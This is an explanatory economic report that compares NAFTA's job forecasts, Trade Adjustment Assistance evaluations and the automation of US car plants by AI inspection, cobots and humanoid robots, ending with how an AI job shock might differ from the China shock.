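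The crisis explains why the forecast for 1995 was wrong, but not why the forecast for the following decade was, since Mexico recovered and the surplus never came back. Arnold's review also wrongly predicted that the balance with Mexico would improve. In it, Arnold argued that a study by Clyde Prestowitz and colleagues was probably wrong to forecast a deficit of $13.5 billion to $30 billion by 1999.

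Even a correct forecast of the trade balance wouldn't have justified the predicted number of jobs, because the calculation, like Scott's later method, leaves out how the rest of the economy adjusts. Arnold points out that the United States had both large trade deficits and full employment in the second half of the 1980s.

The same objection applies to many of NAFTA's critics. Prestowitz and colleagues used a ratio of 30,000 jobs per $1 billion and predicted 400,000 to 900,000 lost jobs. IATP's *False Prophets*, written in 1995, applied the supporters' formula to the new deficit and calculated a loss of about 300,000. If the objection rules out Scott's count, it also rules out the promise of 200,000 jobs. In *NAFTA's Bad Rap* (2008), Hufbauer and Schott dismissed a union-funded estimate of a million lost jobs as "antiquated arithmetic", although they had used similar arithmetic to reach their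 own number fifteen years earlier.

Most economists had been more cautious in 1993. In *The Impact of NAFTA on the United States*, Burfisher, Robinson and Thierfelder (2001) concluded that economists had correctly expected small gains for the United States and larger ones for Mexico. In a passage that DeLong (2017) quotes in *Should-Read*, they call the use of job multipliers the "only blemish" on the debate. That is a fair defense of the research, but the job figures the president announced were based on those multipliers.

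### What the defenders say NAFTA delivered

By 2008, trade among the three countries had more than tripled to about $900 billion a year. Hufbauer and Schott offered a "rough calculation" that NAFTA added $60 billion a year to American income, or $200 a person. This was about 0.4 percent of national output, small but well above most other estimates. Cheaper goods can account for only a little of this gain. In 1993, the two economists had estimated that consumers would gain $2 billion a year from greater efficiency, which Faux calculated as $8 a person.

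Exports grew after NAFTA. According to the Economic Policy Institute, a report that Clinton sent Congress in July 1997 estimated that exports to Mexico and Canada supported 311,000 more jobs in 1996 than before the agreement. By that measure, the administration had kept its promise of 200,000 export-related jobs, though a year later than promised and with exports to Canada included. Neither the estimate nor the promise accounted for imports.

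The defenders' most interesting argument concerns supply chains. Hufbauer and Schott say that an integrated North American industry keeps production in the United States that would otherwise have gone to Asia. A car assembled in Mexico may contain an engine from Michigan and a transmission from Indiana, while a car assembled in Korea probably contains neither. On this view, giving up some assembly work protected the parts plants behind it. Trade within industries and within single companies did grow quickly after 1994, as Congressional Research Service's *NAFTA* reports, and that is what one would expect if the argument were right. But it doesn't tell us where the plants would have gone without NAFTA. Faux objected in 1993 that Mexico might equally attract Asian and European factories that would otherwise have come to the United States, and gave Mercedes-Benz as an example. (Mercedes built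 its Alabama plant anyway.)

Clinton also promised that NAFTA would increase American car exports to Mexico. Mexican law required carmakers to build in Mexico in order to sell there, and the United States was exporting only about 1,000 cars a year to the country. With the rule gone, the Detroit Three expected to ship 60,000 in the first year. The argument was sensible but incomplete, because NAFTA also made it easier for the companies to supply American buyers from Mexico, and sales to Mexican buyers could not make up for that.

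### What a laid-off worker could get

In the September speech, Clinton promised people who lost their jobs because of NAFTA "a reemployment program for training". They got a special branch of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program for workers displaced by foreign competition. The branch opened in 1994 for workers who lost their jobs to imports from Mexico or Canada, or to plants moving there, and Congress merged it into the main program in 2002.

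Before any worker could receive benefits, a group of workers, or their union, employer or state agency, had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. If the department certified the group, each worker could apply for benefits through the state. A waitress who lost her job because a nearby factory had closed would not normally qualify, nor would a factory worker replaced by a robot. The Century Foundation has proposed extending the program to workers displaced by technology.

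Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) describes the benefits under the rules that Congress passed in 2015:

- The program paid for training, help with finding work, and in some cases the cost of a job search or a move.
- Workers in approved training could draw weekly payments equal to their unemployment benefit once that benefit ran out. The two together could last up to 130 weeks.
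- Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years.
- A separate tax credit covered 72.5 percent of health insurance premiums.

This was much more than other unemployed Americans received, but it didn't replace a factory wage. A 55-year-old who went from $30 an hour to $22 would earn $32,000 less over two years of full-time work, and the program would pay her $10,000 of that. If she retrained instead, she might have to live on unemployment-level payments for two and a half years, with no guarantee of a job at the end. Understandably, many people took whatever work they could find.

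About 400,000 workers qualified under the NAFTA branch in the agreement's first decade, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that considers this a small number for the size of the American economy. United Steelworkers' *NAFTA at 20* (2014) counts more than 845,000 manufacturing workers certified because of trade with Mexico and Canada, and calls even this an undercount because the rules were narrow. Both figures count people the government found eligible, many of whom never used the program. Of those who took part in 2021, the Congressional Research Service reports that 51 percent received training and 11 percent received wage insurance. Fewer than 1 percent received an allowance for a job search or a move, although the program was meant to help people in towns where the main employer had left.

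### Two evaluations that disagree

A large evaluation commissioned by the Labor Department found poor results for the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) program. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment insurance, following both groups for four years. Participants earned much less at first, as one would expect of people in classrooms, and in the fourth year they still earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012), a summary of the whole project, put the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

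Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a cleverer method. The Labor Department assigned petitions to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved far more of them than others. Two similar groups of workers could therefore get different decisions because different investigators handled their petitions.

Suppose a lenient investigator approves 80 percent of petitions and a strict one 60 percent. If workers whose cases went to the lenient investigator earn $10,000 more on average over ten years, the extra approvals must account for the difference. Only 20 percent of those workers were approved because they got the lenient investigator, so their average gain is $10,000 divided by 0.2, or $50,000.

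Hyman also estimates the gain at about $50,000 over ten years, using Census records on some 300,000 displaced workers. The gain came from higher pay and from more people staying in work, and training seems to have mattered more than income support. In the hardest-hit regions, approved workers were more likely to change industry and to move. But the yearly gain shrank over time and was gone by the tenth year.

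One reason for the disagreement is the choice of comparison group. People who find a good job quickly don't need TAA, so those who enroll are likely to have worse prospects than others with the same age, schooling and past pay. Matching can't correct for unrecorded differences. Hyman avoids most of this problem because workers didn't choose their investigator.

Timing also matters, because the 2012 evaluation followed people who had lost their jobs in the middle of the decade, and many of them finished training just as the recession of 2007 to 2009 destroyed the jobs they had trained for. Four years is also a short time to recover the cost of long training. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the yearly gains Hyman found had disappeared by year ten, so they must have come fairly early.

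Hyman's estimate of the program's effect is probably the better one for the workers it covers, but it covers only borderline cases, which a different investigator would have decided differently. Workers with an overwhelming case might have gained more or less. A 2026 press release from the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers*, overstates the evidence in saying that workers who went through the program earned $50,000 more, on average, than those who didn't.

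### Compensation with an expiry date

NAFTA's tariff cuts were permanent unless a government acted to end them, but Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which helped displaced workers, expired unless Congress renewed it. Congress had usually renewed it as part of a bargain to open trade further, so workers were most likely to get help when a new trade agreement needed votes. In 2015, for example, Congress renewed TAA alongside a law that made it easier for presidents to get trade agreements approved.

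The 2015 law also excluded new groups of service workers from the program starting in July 2021 and cut the limit on training funds from $450 million a year to $220 million. Roll Call (2021) reported that leading House Democrats blamed Republicans for the cut, although the House had failed to act on a Senate bill to prevent it. A year after the cut, the Labor Department had to stop certifying new groups of workers altogether. The House twice passed bills that would have extended the program to 2028, but neither became law.

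People already in the program kept their benefits, and Congress was still funding them in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The program had been closed to new groups for months when Stellantis moved Belvidere's production to Toluca in 2023, and workers displaced since the closure have had to wait. By March 2026, Sánchez's office counted nearly 200,000 workers with petitions pending. Her bill would revive the program for seven years, but it has only Democratic sponsors and had not left the House Ways and Means Committee as of autumn 2026, according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026). Sanders is among the sponsors of a similar U.S. Senate bill, *To reauthorize the trade adjustment assistance program* (2025).

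This history supports Fain's distrust better than the job forecasts do, because a forecast can be honest and still be wrong. Congress repeatedly had to decide whether to pay for retraining, and by then the people asking for the money had already lost their jobs and most of their leverage. A promise of compensation isn't worth much unless it is in the same law that causes the disruption and lasts as long as the disruption does.

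Defenders of retraining can answer that it was never fairly tried. If a year's course costs $10,000, the $220 million limit covers only 22,000 people. Only about half of participants received training and hardly anyone received help to move, but Hyman still found gains. Even Hufbauer and Schott, who thought NAFTA's benefits exceeded its costs by ten to one, conceded in 2008 that help for displaced workers "remain[ed] inadequate". Fain would probably agree with much of this. Six weeks before his speech on Capitol Hill, he endorsed Sánchez's bill and called TAA "the bare minimum".

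Muhlhausen (2013), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, draws the opposite lesson from the 2012 evaluation and concludes that the program was both ineffective and too generous. Hyman's results make it hard to maintain that the program was ineffective, but they don't show that a larger one would have fully compensated displaced workers. A gain of $50,000 over ten years is $5,000 a year, while the 55-year-old whose pay fell from $30 an hour to $22 is losing $16,000 a year.

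## What AI and robots are doing to work in car plants

Carmakers in the United States already use AI to check welds and paint and to predict when machines will break down, and General Motors has robots fitting parts beside people in Detroit. Humanoid robots, which Fain called part of a "profound threat" at the union's June convention, are still being trained to do the work.

| System | Work it does | Status in late 2026 |
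|---|---|---|
| Cameras in GM's paint shops at Spring Hill and Flint | Find flaws in the finish | In use |
| Sensors on GM's conveyors | Warn of breakdowns | In use |
| About 50 cobots at GM's Factory Zero | Attach parts to vehicles | In use |
| AI weld checks at Factory Zero | Check every weld | On trial |
| Tesla's Optimus humanoid | Factory tasks | On trial |
| Hyundai's Atlas humanoid | Sorting parts, later assembling components | In training, with factory work planned from 2028 |
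| Lear's seat plant for GM's Orion factory | Builds seats with robots and cameras | In preparation for 2027 |
| Stellantis's partnership with Microsoft | AI development | Announced in April 2026 |

### Inspection and maintenance

Inspectors in a body shop traditionally pick out a few parts and test their welds by hand. At Factory Zero, GM is trying an AI weld-monitoring system called WeldBrAIn. Foss and Reyes Hernandez (2026) write in *How smarter AI tools help build better vehicles*, an article for GM's own news site, that the plant has gone from checking four parts per shift to checking every weld on every body. Workers look up the results on a screen and then examine the vehicle in person. GM never paid anyone to test every weld, so most of this checking is new work, and the system could improve quality a great deal while replacing few inspectors.

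Predictive maintenance works similarly. Sensors record a machine's vibration and electrical current, and software flags any reading outside the normal range. If a motor is running hot, the plant can replace it between shifts before it fails. At GE Appliances, a stopped assembly line costs $300 to $500 a minute, according to NPR's *'It can outthink me'*, so preventing one half-hour stoppage saves $9,000 to $15,000. An electrician still has to change the motor, so the company saves mainly on lost production and only a little on wages.

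Some of these systems save labor. When a routine check at GM's Fort Wayne plant found a missed weld, sensor data narrowed the search to fewer than ten of the 5,600 vehicles in the batch. Workers would once have inspected them all, which would have taken days instead of hours. Joe Tavares, an executive at a building technology firm, told FOX 2 Detroit that the final quality checks would be harder to automate than picking up sheet metal. That seems right for a rattle or a badly fitted door, but GM already uses cameras for part of the search for bad paint.

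### Why final assembly is hard to automate

Robots have welded and painted car bodies for decades. Most of the people in an assembly plant work further down the line, fitting wiring, seats and trim to a car that is often moving. Cobots, which limit their speed and force so that they can work next to people, are one attempt to automate some of this work. *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City* (Weber, 2026) reports that GM's cobots are made by the Japanese company Fanuc. Factory Zero also has driverless forklifts and tuggers, the small tractors that pull carts of parts. James Cotton, president of the UAW local at the plant, told the Detroit News in a story carried by the Miami Herald that one cobot had recently malfunctioned, which matters more when no fence separates it from the workers.

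Mikell Taylor, GM's director of robotics strategy, told Perkins (2025), in *How lessons learned from LEGO serve smarter, safer factories*, that a system that succeeds 80 percent of the time may be useful in some industries but doesn't work in car making. On a line that builds 60 cars an hour, it would leave 12 cars an hour for somebody to fix. Even 99.9 percent may be too low. If robots performed 100 operations on each car with that success rate, almost one car in ten would have a fault.

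Taylor added that "there's no getting around" the need for human hands, eyes and judgment. GM published the interview itself, so the comment is partly reassurance for its workforce. The engineering problem is real but may not last. Sam Fiorani of the research firm AutoForecast Solutions told the Detroit News that cobots could prolong assembly jobs because they need people beside them, but robots will eventually replace people on assembly lines everywhere.

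GM has tried this before on the same site. Factory Zero was formerly the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, a showpiece of chief executive Roger Smith's automation drive in the 1980s. Haglund recounts that Smith spent a reported $90 billion on robots and other automation, and that the robots at Hamtramck painted each other instead of the cars. GM also turned an axle plant in Saginaw into a "lights-out" factory, where the only people present were watching the machines. Tesla later had similar trouble automating Model 3 assembly, and in 2018 Elon Musk admitted that "excessive automation" had been a mistake.

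The failure of Smith's robots shows that reorganizing a factory around new machines is slow and expensive, but it is weak evidence that the new machines will fail too, because Smith's had no AI to help them distinguish cars from other robots. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues found a similar pattern in Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI in production became less productive and less profitable at first, while earlier adopters that survived grew faster over time. The adopters also bought more robots and reduced their workforces, so a factory may lose jobs well before the technology pays off.

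### Humanoid robots

Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas. Because Atlas is shaped like a person, it could in principle take over a workstation designed for a person without the company rebuilding the line. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026), gives the production model's specifications. It can lift 50 kilograms briefly and 30 kilograms repeatedly, and it runs for about four hours on a battery, which it changes itself.

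Hyundai is training Atlas robots at a center beside its car plant near Savannah, Georgia. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, reports that the center began pilot operations in June 2026 and was in full operation by September. Trainers there guide the robots through the work by remote control. Hyundai Motor Group plans to start in 2028 with parts sequencing, which means putting parts in the order that the cars needing them will arrive. It aims to move on to assembling components by 2030. The company wants about 25,000 of the robots in Hyundai and Kia plants worldwide, but says it will approve them one process at a time.

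Hyundai's Georgia plant is unusually automated. Hansen (2026), in *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai's Georgia plant, but they can't do everything*, found that cars go through many steps with no person in sight, although people still do crucial work. Haglund counts about one industrial robot for every two workers. The ratio is that high partly because the plant is still hiring. Hyundai expects to eventually have more than 8,000 people there, alongside what the Detroit News put at over 1,000 robots and automated vehicles.

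Asked about job losses, Hyundai's vice chair Jang Jae-hoon said that people would still have to operate, train and maintain the robots. This is true, but his answer leaves open how many. If each robot does one person's work and one technician can look after twenty robots, the plant loses nineteen of the twenty jobs at those stations.

Tesla has put its Optimus humanoid robot into its factories to learn tasks that people do, according to Haglund. This is still a trial, since the robot is learning alongside the workers and hasn't yet replaced any of them.

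### Jobs that never appear

Lear is investing $87 million in a seat plant it is opening in Auburn Hills, Michigan, to supply GM's Orion factory, and expects to create up to 460 jobs there, according to Manufacturing Digital's *Lear Corp is Investing in New Seat Plant in Michigan*. The plant therefore doesn't fit Haglund's description of it as a "dark" factory, one that can run with the lights off because nobody works there.

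Lear is demonstrating fully automated, or "lights-out", assembly in Rochester Hills, Michigan. The project covers a single product, the modules that heat, cool and massage people in car seats, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Lear's "lights-out" vehicle production launches in Michigan*.

The ordinary-looking plant may matter more for employment. Lear's chief executive told investors in the company's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that it was building robots and vision systems into the Orion operation from the start, to lower its costs "from day one". When an old plant automates, it lays people off and the state receives a notice, whereas a new plant hires fewer people to begin with. If Lear would have needed 600 workers with older equipment, the missing 140 jobs won't appear in any layoff figure. Scott's estimate of jobs lost to trade with Mexico included jobs that were never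 created, so a fair comparison with AI has to include them too.

Lear's hourly workforce fell by 22,000 worldwide in two years, according to the company's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). Automation can't account for all of the decline. Lear attributed $70 million of its 2025 savings to automation and digital tools, and $85 million to restructuring.

Some of the savings came from software rather than robots. One program tracks how long each step on the factory floor takes, so managers can find bottlenecks and move people to them. Lear credits it with a 3 to 5 percent gain in efficiency at its seat plants in North America and Europe, which is roughly the work of 30 to 50 people in a plant of 1,000.

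AI is also changing engineering work. GM is working with the chipmaker Nvidia on digital twins, which are virtual copies of assembly lines that let engineers test a new layout before anyone moves a machine (MT Newswires, *General Motors, Nvidia to Develop Custom AI Systems for Vehicles, Manufacturing*, 2025). Stellantis has a newer agreement with Microsoft to develop AI, but such agreements are little evidence of how AI will affect jobs until the tools are in use.

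### What caused the recent layoffs

GM laid off about 1,300 workers at Factory Zero, its electric truck and SUV plant, in March 2026. *General Motors extends idle period at Detroit EV plant* (Ellichipuram, 2026) reports that GM stopped production there because the vehicles weren't selling. GM was meanwhile preparing to build more heavy-duty trucks, which were in strong demand, in Flint. Factory Zero had around 50 cobots by June, and Audacy summed this up as "cutting humans and adding robots", which wrongly suggests that the robots took the jobs. Factory Zero had also cut about 1,200 jobs permanently in October 2025, according to AI Directory.

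Cotton told the Detroit News that GM should bring back some of his members instead of installing cobots. Andrew Bergman, one of the laid-off workers, said GM was using the layoffs to install machines that could "take away future work". On this view, weak sales caused the layoffs, but the cobots may determine how many workers return. GM could settle whether they do by publishing the labor hours per vehicle before and after the shutdown.

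Tariffs have also caused layoffs. In April 2025 Stellantis temporarily laid off about 900 workers in Michigan and Indiana after new tariffs led it to pause assembly plants in Canada and Mexico. Tariffs also encourage automation, because a supplier that moves work back from a low-wage country has more reason to automate it. Lear's chief executive has promoted its automated seat modules to investors as a way to bring production back at low cost. A politician could truthfully announce that such a plant had returned from Mexico even if machines now did most of the work.

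The most detailed forecast for Michigan, MI Auto Workforce Hub's *2026 Auto Workforce Transition Report* (2026), projects little change in the state's core auto jobs, from 173,000 in 2024 to about 175,000 in 2030. Vehicle assembly would gain about 13,000 jobs, while parts makers would lose more than 11,200, largely because electric cars don't need transmissions, exhausts or fuel injection. Layoff notices between January 2022 and October 2025 covered about 7,800 workers at automakers and a similar number at suppliers, many of them small firms in small towns.

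This forecast may be too optimistic about automation's effect on jobs. It shows assembly jobs growing by 27.2 percent, and one of the forecasts behind the report shows the state's vehicle production rising by 27.5 percent over the decade. Together, these figures imply that each worker will build hardly any more vehicles in 2030 than now. If output per worker rose by 2 percent a year, the same production would require only about 6,300 more assembly workers, and Michigan's core auto employment would fall by roughly 5,000 instead of rising.

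### What researchers have measured

*Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, gives the best-known estimate of jobs lost to robots. Its method resembles Hakobyan and McLaren's for NAFTA. It compares American commuting zones between 1990 and 2007, and calculates each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how fast those industries were adopting robots in Europe. It uses European adoption because American companies might have bought robots in response to local conditions, such as a shortage of workers.

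Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. After allowing for the benefits of cheaper goods to other parts of the country, they estimated that each robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs nationally. At that rate, GM's 50 cobots would eliminate about 165 jobs, far fewer than the 1,300 in the March layoff. The estimate is based on an earlier generation of mostly large, fenced robots, so it gives only a sense of scale.

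In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots reduced factory employment but new service jobs made up for the loss. Existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, while young people found fewer openings. In France, Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) found that companies that bought robots expanded and hired, but their competitors shrank enough to reduce overall employment. A carmaker can therefore truthfully say that its automated plants are adding jobs even if the industry as a whole is losing them.

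None of these studies covers robots that learn. The evidence on physical AI in car plants so far is mostly company announcements and a few installations.

### A plant with 1,000 workers

Higher productivity usually reduces employment in a car plant, even if the company passes the savings on to buyers. Suppose new machines raise output per worker by 25 percent in a plant of 1,000 people. The plant could then build the same number of cars with 800. If the plant's labor accounts for 10 percent of a car's price, saving a fifth of that labor lets the company cut the price by 2 percent. If each 1 percent off the price adds 1.5 percent to sales, sales rise by 3 percent and the plant needs 824 workers.

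In general,

$$L_1=\frac{L_0}{1+g}\left(1+\varepsilon\,s\,\frac{g}{1+g}\right)$$

where $L_0$ and $L_1$ are employment before and after, $g$ is the rise in output per worker, $s$ is labor's share of the price, and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage rise in sales for each 1 percent cut in price.

To keep all 1,000 jobs, the plant would have to sell 25 percent more cars. With a price cut of only 2 percent, buyers would have to respond more than eight times as strongly as in the example. The plant keeps more jobs if suppliers automate too. If labor throughout the supply chain makes up half the price and every firm becomes 25 percent more productive, the price falls by 10 percent, sales rise by 15 percent, and 920 of the plant's jobs remain. If the company keeps the savings as profit or spends them on the robots, only 800 remain.

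The example's most important assumption is that the plant would keep its 1,000 workers without the machines. If it would instead lose 30 percent of its sales to a cheaper rival, it would need only 700 workers, and automation would save 124 jobs. Automation saves jobs if the plant would otherwise lose more than about 18 percent of its sales. The calculation also assumes that the working week stays the same. Cutting it from 40 hours to 32 would bring employment back to 1,000 at the original level of sales, but keeping weekly pay the same would use up the savings in labor cost.

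### The automakers' case

Automakers mostly argue from that last comparison, between a plant that automates and one that loses its customers. Fiorani told the Detroit News that a company that doesn't automate is "giving up a competitive advantage to someone else", and companies fear Chinese carmakers most. China installed 295,045 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States installed 34,164, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of North American Manufacturing* (Sánchez García, Aparicio González et al., 2026). These totals cover every industry, and China has many times as many factory workers, so the gap per worker is much smaller.

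Automation can also weaken the incentive to move production to Mexico, which complicates the comparison of AI to NAFTA. By the UAW's figures, an hour of autoworkers' labor costs $29.60 more in the United States than in Mexico. If a car takes 20 hours to assemble, building it in Mexico saves $592 in labor costs. If machines reduce that to 16 hours in both countries, the saving falls to about $474. Sánchez García and colleagues cite research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that links robots in rich countries to slower growth in offshoring since 2010, especially in industries that use a lot of labor.

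Companies also point to investment. *GM just boosted its U.S. manufacturing spend to $6 billion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that GM committed more than $6 billion to American manufacturing in twelve months. GM will start building gasoline trucks and SUVs at Orion in early 2027. GE Appliances recently added 600 jobs in Georgia, and its head of manufacturing told NPR that AI helps the company compete with factories that pay less. Lear said its automation was one reason it won its largest-ever contract to take over another supplier's seat business. If Lear had been less efficient, another company would have the work, perhaps in another country.

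Car assembly involves heavy lifting and years of repeating the same movement, which wears out shoulders, backs and hands. Ford is redesigning its Louisville plant around three smaller assembly lines so that workers make fewer awkward movements when installing parts. Even Bergman agrees that technology could make the work safer. A machine that lifts seats can protect a worker's back, but the worker gets little benefit if the company then eliminates the job.

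The competitive case is strong for a plant in real danger of losing its work, but outsiders usually can't tell which plants those are. That case also doesn't settle how a company should divide the gains. Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* presents this as the main disagreement between the two sides, since the union wants a guarantee that higher productivity won't simply mean fewer jobs. GM earned $4.25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 22 percent more than a year earlier, according to figures Audacy cites, so it could probably afford some guarantee.

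Skilled workers have better prospects than most. The Michigan forecast shows growing demand for electricians, millwrights and machinery mechanics, which supports the hopeful view that Cheryl Thompson, the Ford veteran, gave FOX 2 Detroit. It shows the largest losses in occupations that require the least education and training. Retraining could move some of those workers into the skilled trades, but a plant that replaces 200 assemblers won't need that many more electricians.

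### Sanders's ten years and the Senate estimate

Sanders's prediction that manufacturing jobs will no longer exist in ten years is very unlikely to come true. American factories would have to lose all 12.6 million of their jobs, an average of 1.26 million a year. They lost fewer than 600,000 a year between 2000 and 2010, a period that included the China shock and the financial crisis.

The number of robots required is another obstacle. At 3.3 jobs per robot, replacing 12.6 million workers would take about 3.8 million robots, or 380,000 a year for ten years, which is eleven times what the United States installed in 2024. Hyundai's planned robot factory, with a capacity of 30,000 a year, could supply about 8 percent of that annual number if it exported none. The prediction isn't physically impossible, because more capable robots might each replace more people, and China has installed nearly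 300,000 robots in a year. But Hyundai, one of the most ambitious carmakers in robotics, expects its humanoids to be assembling components in 2030, which leaves little time for them to take over everything else.

Six months before Sanders spoke, his own staff made a less extreme forecast. In *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs over ten years. Team assemblers, who build products in groups in car plants and elsewhere, could lose 924,408 of those jobs, or 61 percent of their occupation.

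The staff got these numbers by giving ChatGPT the federal government's descriptions of jobs throughout the economy and asking it to predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. The numbers are based on a chatbot's judgments about what is technically possible, though a count as exact as 924,408 makes them look like measurements. The staff disclosed this method, acknowledged that "no one knows exactly what will happen," and described the result as one possible future in which companies adopt the technology aggressively.

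Even a perfect list of the tasks that could be automated wouldn't show how many jobs would be lost. An assembler might spend 60 percent of her time on movements that a robot could make, and the rest noticing problems such as a cracked clip or a misplaced hose. If the two kinds of work can be separated, a company could give the movements to robots and keep four out of ten assemblers to check for problems. But if she notices the cracked clip only because she is holding it, the company may need all ten until a robot can do both.

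## How an AI shock would differ from a trade shock

AI could eliminate a great many jobs without causing the kind of harm NAFTA did, because the harm from a lost job depends on who loses it, how many neighbors lose theirs in the same year, and who else is hiring nearby. Fain concludes that the result will be the same unless workers gain power, but that holds only if AI resembles NAFTA in these ways.

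Economists have mostly compared AI with the China shock, the job losses that followed the rapid growth of Chinese imports in the 1990s and 2000s. Much of the evidence on the China shock also applies to NAFTA, because both raised import competition in particular industries and so hurt the towns that depended on them. The China shock was larger and faster, which makes its effects easier to measure. In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, Autor, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology economist who coined the term "China shock" with two colleagues, told Mounk that factory job losses from both shocks were associated with higher death rates.

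The evidence is less useful for cars. Chinese competitors took sales from American makers of shoes, toys and computers, whereas under NAFTA the Detroit companies themselves could move work to Mexico.

### Who is exposed, and where

The most detailed comparison is *AI versus the China Shock*, published in June 2026 by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. The group's economists calculated how much Chinese imports grew between 1991 and 2007 as a share of each American industry's output, and assigned that figure to everyone who worked in the industry. The figure was zero for 82 percent of workers and below 15 percentage points for another 14 percent. The remaining 5 percent, about 6 million people, all worked in manufacturing industries where it was 15 points or more. In footwear it reached 77 points.

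No similar figure exists for AI, so the group used ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Human reviewers and an early version of GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, rated tasks by whether AI could at least halve the time they take, with extra software built around it if necessary. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this threshold. If a bookkeeper has 20 tasks and 12 meet it, bookkeeping is 60 percent exposed.

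Nobody knows how much exposure puts a job in danger, so the group tried several cutoffs. Less than 1 percent of workers are in occupations with at least 90 percent exposure, and 27 percent are in occupations with at least 50 percent.

| | Workers most exposed to Chinese imports | Workers with at least half their tasks exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the workforce | 5% | 27% |
| High school education or less | About 60% | 17% |
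| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |
| Exposure of the ten most exposed local labor markets, relative to the average | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

The group concludes that AI threatens the kinds of people and places that came through the China shock well. Low-paid factory workers in the exposed industries lost about 1.2 years' worth of their starting pay over the next 16 years, or $36,000 for someone who started on $30,000. The best-paid third lost almost nothing, because they moved to other companies and industries early. On The New Bazaar's *AI Shock vs the China Shock* (2026), Adam Ozimek, the group's chief economist, made the same point about places. Raleigh and San Jose were among the areas most exposed to Chinese imports but did fine, which he attributes to educated residents who started businesses and found new uses for local labor and capital.

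Scattered losses are also easier to absorb. About 30 million American jobs end each year through layoffs and closures, and most of the workers who lose them find other jobs. Finding one is much harder when many people in the same town are looking too.

This is good evidence about the past, but it may not apply to AI. Educated workers could escape the China shock because professional and office work was growing. If AI reduces hiring across most of that work at once, an accountant who loses her job can't rely on finding one as an analyst.

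The contrast between 5.8 and 1.2 is also less reassuring than it looks, because AI exposure is spread evenly partly as a result of being high nearly everywhere. As a rough illustration, suppose that 5 percent of workers in the average local labor market are in the group most exposed to Chinese imports, and that the equivalent average for AI is 27 percent. A place with 5.8 times the average for imports would then have 29 percent of its workers in the most exposed group, and a place with 1.2 times the average for AI would have 32 percent.

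An exposed worker may keep her job. The group cites estimates that Chinese imports eliminated 1 to 2 million jobs. The upper figure equals a third of the 6 million most exposed workers. If AI eliminated jobs at the same rate among the 27 percent of workers exposed to it, the loss would be 9 percent of the workforce, or about 14 million jobs.

The Economic Innovation Group thinks this kind of outcome is unlikely. AI on that scale would need many more data centers, which take time to build. The Federal Reserve can also respond to a national slump by cutting interest rates, while it can do little for a single town. The point about interest rates is right for an ordinary recession but less convincing here, because companies might meet the extra demand from lower rates with more AI instead of more people.

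Autor has a different objection to inferring job losses from exposure, which is that technology can affect two exposed occupations in opposite ways. In the interview with Mounk, he pointed out that ride-hailing apps made it unnecessary for drivers to know the streets, so more people could do the work and existing drivers faced more competition. Accounting software, by contrast, took over the bookkeeping and left accountants with planning and forecasting. If an AI system can guide a novice through repairing a conveyor, an electrician at Ford might keep her job, but her skills might become less scarce, which could lower her pay.

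### Software and robots threaten different towns

The exposure ratings are out of date for office work. By late 2026, AI agents could carry out long tasks by themselves. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the best public models complete half of the software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The 27 percent figure therefore probably understates what AI can now help with.

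The ratings have limited use for factory work because they concern software. Reviewers asked whether a language model could speed up a task, and a language model can't fit a door seal. Even if a robot could fit one, the ratings would barely change.

Physical AI would affect different people. It would be most useful in factories, many of which are in towns where a few plants support much of the local economy. If humanoid robots work as well as Hyundai hopes, the people exposed would be a lot like the 5 percent in the table's first column. Their adjustment would then likely be hard, based on the Economic Innovation Group's own finding that the places with the least educated residents recovered worst.

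Autoworkers are hard to place in this scheme. Well-paid workers adapted best to the China shock, and at the UAW's average of $35.30 an hour, a full-time American autoworker makes about $73,000 a year. But much of that pay comes from a union contract and from skills that are worth most in a car plant. An assembler with a high school education who loses that job probably won't find another that pays as much. Autor similarly describes the factory jobs lost to trade as well-paid, steady work for men without degrees who found "nothing comparable".

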